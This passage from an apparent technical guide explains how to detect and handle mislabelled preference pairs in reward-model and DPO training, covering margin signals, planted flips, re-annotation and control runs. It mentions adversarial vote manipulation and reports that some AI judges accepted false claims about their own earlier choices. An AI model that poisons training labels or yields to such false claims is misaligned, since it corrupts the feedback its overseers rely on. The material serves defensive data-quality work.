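Driss and colleagues also tested the method on real manipulation rather than simulated flips, mixing human votes with 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged votes could harm ordinary training, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Dataweighting restored performance in almost all mixtures, and the weights of the flagged votes fell even though the method had no labels identifying them. But Arena had already caught these votes, so they may be easier to recognise than those of a careful attacker. They may also be random or irrelevant rather than systematically reversed.

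Two theorems about a simplified regression problem explain why a trusted set can correct errors that more training data can't. In the first, half the training labels have a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. Adding more training data preserves the bias, and fine-tuning on a small target set can't fully remove it. But searching every training subset of a given size for the one with the lowest target loss recovers the right answer as the training data grow, even with only four target examples. In the second, the search becomes almost certain to exclude every wrong label as the errors grow, if there are enough clean examples. This fits the finding that flips on clear-cut pairs are easier to catch. Such a search is infeasible on real data, and Driss and colleagues don't claim that their practical method finds the best subset.

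Dataweighting depends on the target labels being right where the training labels are wrong. One of the two target sets, Expert, consists of filtered Arena votes on sophisticated prompts. If Arena voters tend to mistake padding for quality, Expert probably contains the same error, and so do the test pairs drawn from it. Dataweighting would then reinforce the bias, and the test score would improve. The science and code set is less exposed to this problem because many of its labels don't come from popular votes.

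A correct label can also get a low weight. With a science target, a correct label on a pair of poems may lose weight because it doesn't help with science. The weights can overfit too. When the researchers trained on the full set of votes with Expert as the target, the first few adjustments improved the test loss, but later ones improved only the target loss.

Using a trusted set to *select* pairs can even create a length bias. Driss and colleagues tried TracIn, an older method that estimates how much each training example helps on the target, and kept the top 10% of pairs. The shorter response had won 40.3% of the time in the full set of votes, but 80.6% of the time in the pairs they kept. A reward model trained on those pairs had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. They note that this doesn't prove that length caused the failure, but it is a reason to compare response lengths before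 and after any filtering.

### Margins from a different model family

A cheaper source of outside evidence is a reward model from another family. If it hasn't learned the length rule, its margins will be negative for the 30 wrong labels in the example and positive for the ten correct ones, the reverse of the first model's margins. If it has learned the rule, its agreement with the first model will look like confirmation. If each model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, both will be wrong on only 4% of pairs when their mistakes are independent, but on 20% when they make all the same mistakes.

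The second model's usefulness depends on whether it learned from different judgments, not on its name or architecture. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between implicit margins from two sizes of Llama, but even two different model families could share many mistakes if they were trained on the same public preference data. Many developers also use labels from the same few AI judges, so a length bias in one judge can reach models that otherwise have little in common.

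Driss and colleagues had an outside model, Gemini 3 Flash, relabel the Arena pairs, and it agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. On the Expert test, a reward model trained on 110,000 Gemini labels did worse than one trained on 45,000 human votes. Simply combining the two sets didn't beat the human votes alone, but combining them with dataweighting gave the best result.

However, the Expert test also relies on human votes, so wherever voters mistakenly preferred a padded answer and Gemini chose the concise one, the test counted Gemini as wrong. The 32% of pairs on which Gemini and the voters disagree could include mistakes by either side as well as close calls, and the votes and Gemini's labels aren't enough to tell these apart.

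## Testing a margin signal before relying on it

Detection rates from one dataset or model don't carry over to another. RW-DPO, for example, detected flipped labels far more reliably in a simulation than with a real language model. Before dropping pairs or reversing their labels, a trainer should use a few training runs and some fresh labels to find out what the margins detect in their own dataset.

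### Planting known flips

Deliberate errors show how many flips a flagging rule finds and how many correct labels it flags by mistake. The test has four steps:

1. Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs, and keep a list of them.
2. Split the dataset into two halves and train one model on each half, planted flips included.
3. Score each half with the model that didn't train on it, and apply the flagging rule to these held-out margins.
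4. Compare the flags with the list.

The planted flips have to stay in the training data because real errors would be there too, and errors in the training data shrink the margins that the rule depends on. A trainer who plans to use margins from partway through training should also repeat steps 3 and 4 at several checkpoints. Cho and colleagues did this for GAPO at five checkpoints, using the same 2,000 pairs and the same flips each time so that differences between checkpoints couldn't come from a change of sample.

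Luo and colleagues argue that the false-flag rate decides whether a correction method is usable, and that researchers routinely leave it out. It matters so much because correct labels usually far outnumber flipped ones. With a flip rate ε, a detection rate D and a false-flag rate F,

flag precision = εD / [εD + (1 − ε)F]

Here is what a detection rate of 30% and a false-flag rate of 12%, roughly RW-DPO's rates with the language model, would mean for 10,000 pairs:

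| | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at the start | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Flipped labels flagged | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Correct labels flagged | 1,080 | 960 | 840 |
| Flag precision | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Wrong labels after reversing every flagged label | 1,780 | 2,360 | 2,940 |
| Share of wrong labels after dropping every flagged pair | 8.1% | 16.6% | 25.4% |

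At a flip rate of 10%, reversing every flagged label nearly doubles the number of wrong labels. At 30%, it only reduces the number from 3,000 to 2,940. Reversal breaks even when half the flagged labels are wrong, which happens here at a flip rate of F/(D + F), or 29%. Dropping the flagged pairs lowers the share of wrong labels whenever D is larger than F, but at a 10% flip rate it discards 1,080 correct labels along with 300 wrong ones. A stricter cutoff may do better, so the trainer should repeat the calculation for several cutoffs.

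Precision in the test depends on the flip rate the trainer chose, so it is a poor guide to precision on the real errors. The dataset's own errors also distort the measured detection and false-flag rates. Suppose 10% of the original labels are wrong, and a rule flags 40% of wrong labels and 8% of correct ones. Flipping a label that was already wrong makes it right, so the measured detection rate is 37% instead of 40%. The untouched pairs still contain the original errors, so the measured false-flag rate is 11% instead of 8%. The rule is therefore somewhat better than the test suggests, provided that it catches real errors as readily as planted ones.

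A signal that handles random flips may not handle real errors, because real errors often follow a pattern. Dr.DPO coped with random flips but did worse than plain DPO when the flips depended on length. The trainer should therefore repeat the test with flips that favour longer responses, then with flips only on clear-cut pairs, and then with flips only on close pairs. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, RW-DPO with settings for recovering flips reversed 27% of the flipped labels when the flips were limited to pairs with a true gap of at least 1.5, and 85% when the gap was at least 4.5. In both cases, 98–99% of the reversals were right, so reversal can be quite safe for careless errors on easy pairs.

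In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and flipped some of the labels to introduce a known bias. They flipped 6.56% in one version to favour longer responses, and 4.17% in another to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. To find the flipped labels, they estimated how much each training pair raised the reward model's loss on a trusted set built for that bias, such as 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise. This method, which doesn't use margins, beat GPT-4o and several outlier detectors.

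Low flip rates like these reduce any detector's precision. At a flip rate of 6.56%, even a rule that caught 80% of flipped pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would have a precision of only 0.36. When Min and colleagues applied their method to the original data, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. If the other 53 labels were correct, reversing all 100 would leave slightly more errors than before.

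### Re-annotating a sample from each margin band

Planted flips can't show how many real errors a dataset contains. To estimate that, the trainer sorts the pairs by held-out margin, divides them into bands, and has several people judge about 100 pairs from each band.

Suppose the checks find wrong labels on 60% of pairs in the lowest 5% of the dataset by margin, on 15% in the next 20%, and on 2% in the remaining 75%. The overall error rate is then 7.5%, and a rule that flags only the lowest band detects 40% of the wrong labels. Checking only the flagged pairs would have given the rule's precision but not its detection rate. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*, and note that they couldn't measure detection or false flags because nobody knew which labels were wrong. They suggest building a dataset with partly verified labels, and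 checking a sample from every band produces a small dataset of this kind.

The annotators should compare both responses afresh, in random order, without seeing the recorded label. Asking people to confirm or explain an existing label is a much weaker check. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found this in a study of "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the response they had *not* chosen as their selection and asked them to justify it.

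Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. About a fifth of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped text, about a third drew on the response the participant had really chosen, and another third were too vague to trace. The study therefore shows that a person's willingness to defend a label is poor evidence that the label records their choice, but not that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. Participants also saw only one response while justifying it, and a swap might be easier to notice with both on the screen.

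AI judges need the same precaution. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some seemed to rely on their own written reasons to catch the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time when it had given only its choice, compared with 1.5% when it had also given reasons.

### How much three or five labels reveal

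Suppose the trainer re-annotates 100 pairs with mildly negative margins. The table shows how many would get a unanimous verdict against the recorded label, assuming a mixture of four kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Number | Chance that a new label contradicts the old one | All three new labels contradict it | All five contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label on a clear pair | 30 | 95% | 25.7 | 23.2 |
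| Close call | 30 | 50% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Honest minority label, tastes split 80–20 | 20 | 80% | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| Correct label, model wrong | 20 | 5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 39.7 | 30.7 |

Three labels are enough to rule out cases where the label was correct and the model was wrong, along with most close calls. But only 65% of the unanimous verdicts point to a flipped label. With five labels the share rises only to 76%, because honest minority labels remain. Where possible, the trainer should ask the original annotator to label those pairs again.

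Counting votes can't distinguish close calls from evenly disputed pairs either, but recording how strongly annotators prefer a response helps. If half the population strongly prefers each response, three annotators will express strong preferences on both sides 75% of the time, and five will 94% of the time. For an 80–20 split, those figures fall to 48% and 67%, so five annotators would miss the minority on about a third of such pairs.

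More labels can also make the majority verdict worse. If a bug is so hard to spot that each annotator has a 30% chance of choosing the correct program, the majority is right 22% of the time with three annotators and 16% with five. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could have a similar effect. If stress or distressing material shifts everyone's judgments in the same direction, averaging won't remove the shift, even if people work independently. They propose this as a hypothesis to test and offer no measurements. Correlated mistakes also make extra labels less informative. If the correlation between annotators is 0.25, averaging five labels is only about as precise as averaging 2.5 independent ones.

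In these cases the trainer needs different evidence, such as running the code or looking up the fact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* re-annotated its own verified data and found that people without AI help for fact-checking did worse than people with it, particularly on objective tasks. It also found that AI judges had strong biases that differed from model to model, so switching judges can affect the labels.

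Agreement among AI judges is therefore easy to overrate. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used three more AI judges to assess all 2,400 responses in a legal dataset. When the pairs were rebuilt from their assessments, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed, so the labels hardly depended on which judge supplied them. But all four judges could share a mistake about the law.

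*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compares AI labels with human judgments. Three AI judges labelled pairs of grammar corrections, and four human annotators then judged 50 pairs on which the AI judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split. The annotators reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the AI label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs (24 of 31) and 57.9% of the split ones (11 of 19). The difference in consensus rates is probably real, but chance could easily produce the difference in agreement with the AI labels, so 50 pairs per group is too few to decide whether to reverse labels.

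### Comparing training runs with the right controls

A filter can improve a model without detecting any wrong labels. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, one method kept the 6,000 prompts with the most descriptive tags, without using the labels. On Anthropic's data, it raised the trained model's average score, as measured by a held-out reward model, from 6.00 to 6.72. Dropping the pairs with the lowest margins raised it only to 6.33, even with the best of the four cutoffs Yeh and Li tried.

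The control for a filter is to drop the same number of pairs at random. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, using DPO on UltraFeedback with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five random seeds. They corrupted some pairs by flipping labels and mixing up responses from different prompts. The table shows how often each model ranked unaltered test pairs correctly.

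| Pairs dropped | No added corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 50.1 | 43.0 |
| Random 10% | 54.2 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| 10% chosen by margin | 56.5 | 54.4 | 48.6 |

Dropping pairs at random changed almost nothing, so the margins carried information. They may be worse at detecting simple label flips, because a response to the wrong prompt is an easy error to spot.

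A margin signal can look more useful than it is if it isn't compared with random selection. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), training on the pairs with the largest margins gave an average score of 61.01, compared with 59.96 for the smallest. Randomly selected pairs scored 60.76, so choosing the largest margins gained only 0.25 points over random selection. All three sets left out near-ties, which probably made the choice matter less.

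One random subset isn't enough for comparison, because subsets vary. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) drew three random subsets for each country, each the same size as the filtered data, and found that removing data arbitrarily could make a reward model worse.

If the method weights pairs instead of dropping them, the trainer can shuffle the weights among the pairs and train again, which keeps the same set of weights but breaks their link to the labels. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports this test for weights based on human preference, with ten shuffles in each of four settings. In every setting, the real weights improved the preference margin more than any of the ten shuffles did. Uninformative weights would beat ten shuffles by luck one time in eleven in a single setting, so the evidence is strong only because the result held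 in all four.

Replacing the weights with a constant equal to their average shows how much of the gain comes from training less hard overall. *GAW-PO* (2026) weights the tokens of rejected responses and compares its learned weights with a constant weight of 0.489 and with random weights. The learned weights scored higher by an average of 2.09 and 3.36 points, respectively, and the gains were by far the largest in coding among the reported tests.

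Label smoothing is another control, since it treats every pair alike. If a margin-based correction doesn't outperform it, using the individual margins brought no benefit.

The judge of these runs should be a model that neither supplied the margins nor trained on the same labels. Otherwise, its ratings may be misleading. Yeh and Li reversed the labels in Anthropic's data that GPT-4o disagreed with, then trained a model on the result. GPT-4o rated the new model as good as or better than the original on 57% of prompts, but the held-out reward model gave it a lower score than the original, 5.77 compared with 6.00.

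### Why ranking accuracy is a poor check

Many teams would judge these runs by accuracy, meaning how often the model ranks held-out pairs correctly. To test how well accuracy reveals corrupted labels, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data with up to half the labels flipped at random. An 86-million-parameter model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It fell by 17.4 points at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The same model's average margin on test pairs halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and a 2-billion-parameter model's margin halved at 32.6%.

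Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and random label flips mostly shrink the margin's size. At a flip rate of 16.3%, for example, the best-fitting margin for a true gap of 3 is 1.4, which is still positive. But a trainer who uses margins as weights, targets or cutoffs would be using very different values.

Gains and losses on individual pairs can also cancel out in average accuracy. At a 10% flip rate, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the trainer can measure by training twice on the same labels. The correlation between reward and response length also rose, from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. Accuracy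 doesn't measure that shift, and might even rise because of it if the test labels share the length bias.

Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. At a 50% flip rate, the picks were no better than random, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. A model's own rewards are therefore not evidence that training on them worked.

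Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. This doesn't fit the theory, which predicts that flips on close pairs do the least harm. Reversing every label on close pairs teaches a consistent mistake about subtle differences, but that doesn't explain why reversing the clearest labels did so little. Until someone explains this, it isn't safe to assume that flips on close pairs are harmless, but trainers can test it by deliberately flipping some.

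### Choosing what to do with each band

Dropping suspect pairs is usually safer than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li compared the two treatments using five detection methods on four datasets, and dropping gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Reversing a label can't fix a pair with a poor prompt, and many of the 50 flagged HelpSteer2 pairs they examined had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data.

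In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the labels that a reward model contradicted (25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a set of Reddit summaries), and DPO then improved more over its starting model on both datasets. Yeh and Li, however, found that reversing the lowest-margin labels in Anthropic's data lowered the average reward from 6.00 to 5.25. The two teams used different models and measures, so the conflict doesn't show which result holds in general, but it is a good reason to test reversal on the dataset in question.

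If the trainer re-annotates 100 pairs from a band, about 60 labels must turn out to be wrong before the trainer can be 95% confident that reversing the whole band would remove more errors than it adds. Different bands in the same dataset may need different treatment:

| Test result | Action |
|---|---|
| The rule flags planted flips hardly more often than correct labels | **Keep** the labels and ignore the margins |
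| Annotators split, with weak preferences or none | **Keep** the pair, with a soft label near 0.5 |
| Annotators split, with strong preferences on both sides | **Keep** every label and record the split |
| The rule finds flips better than chance, but fewer than half its flags are right | **Down-weight** the flagged pairs, if the real weights beat shuffled ones |
| Right and wrong labels are mixed in a band that teaches a needed skill, such as maths | **Relabel** the band with automated tests or experts |
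| The rule fails on flips that follow a pattern, such as longer responses winning | **Relabel** pairs of that kind, using evidence that doesn't share the bias |
| At least 60 of 100 re-annotated labels are wrong, and the errors look like slips | **Reverse** the labels in that band |
| Many prompts are unusable, or both responses are bad | **Drop** the pairs |
| Many labels are wrong but too few to justify reversal, and dropping the band beats a random filter | **Drop** the band, after checking that no skill gets worse |
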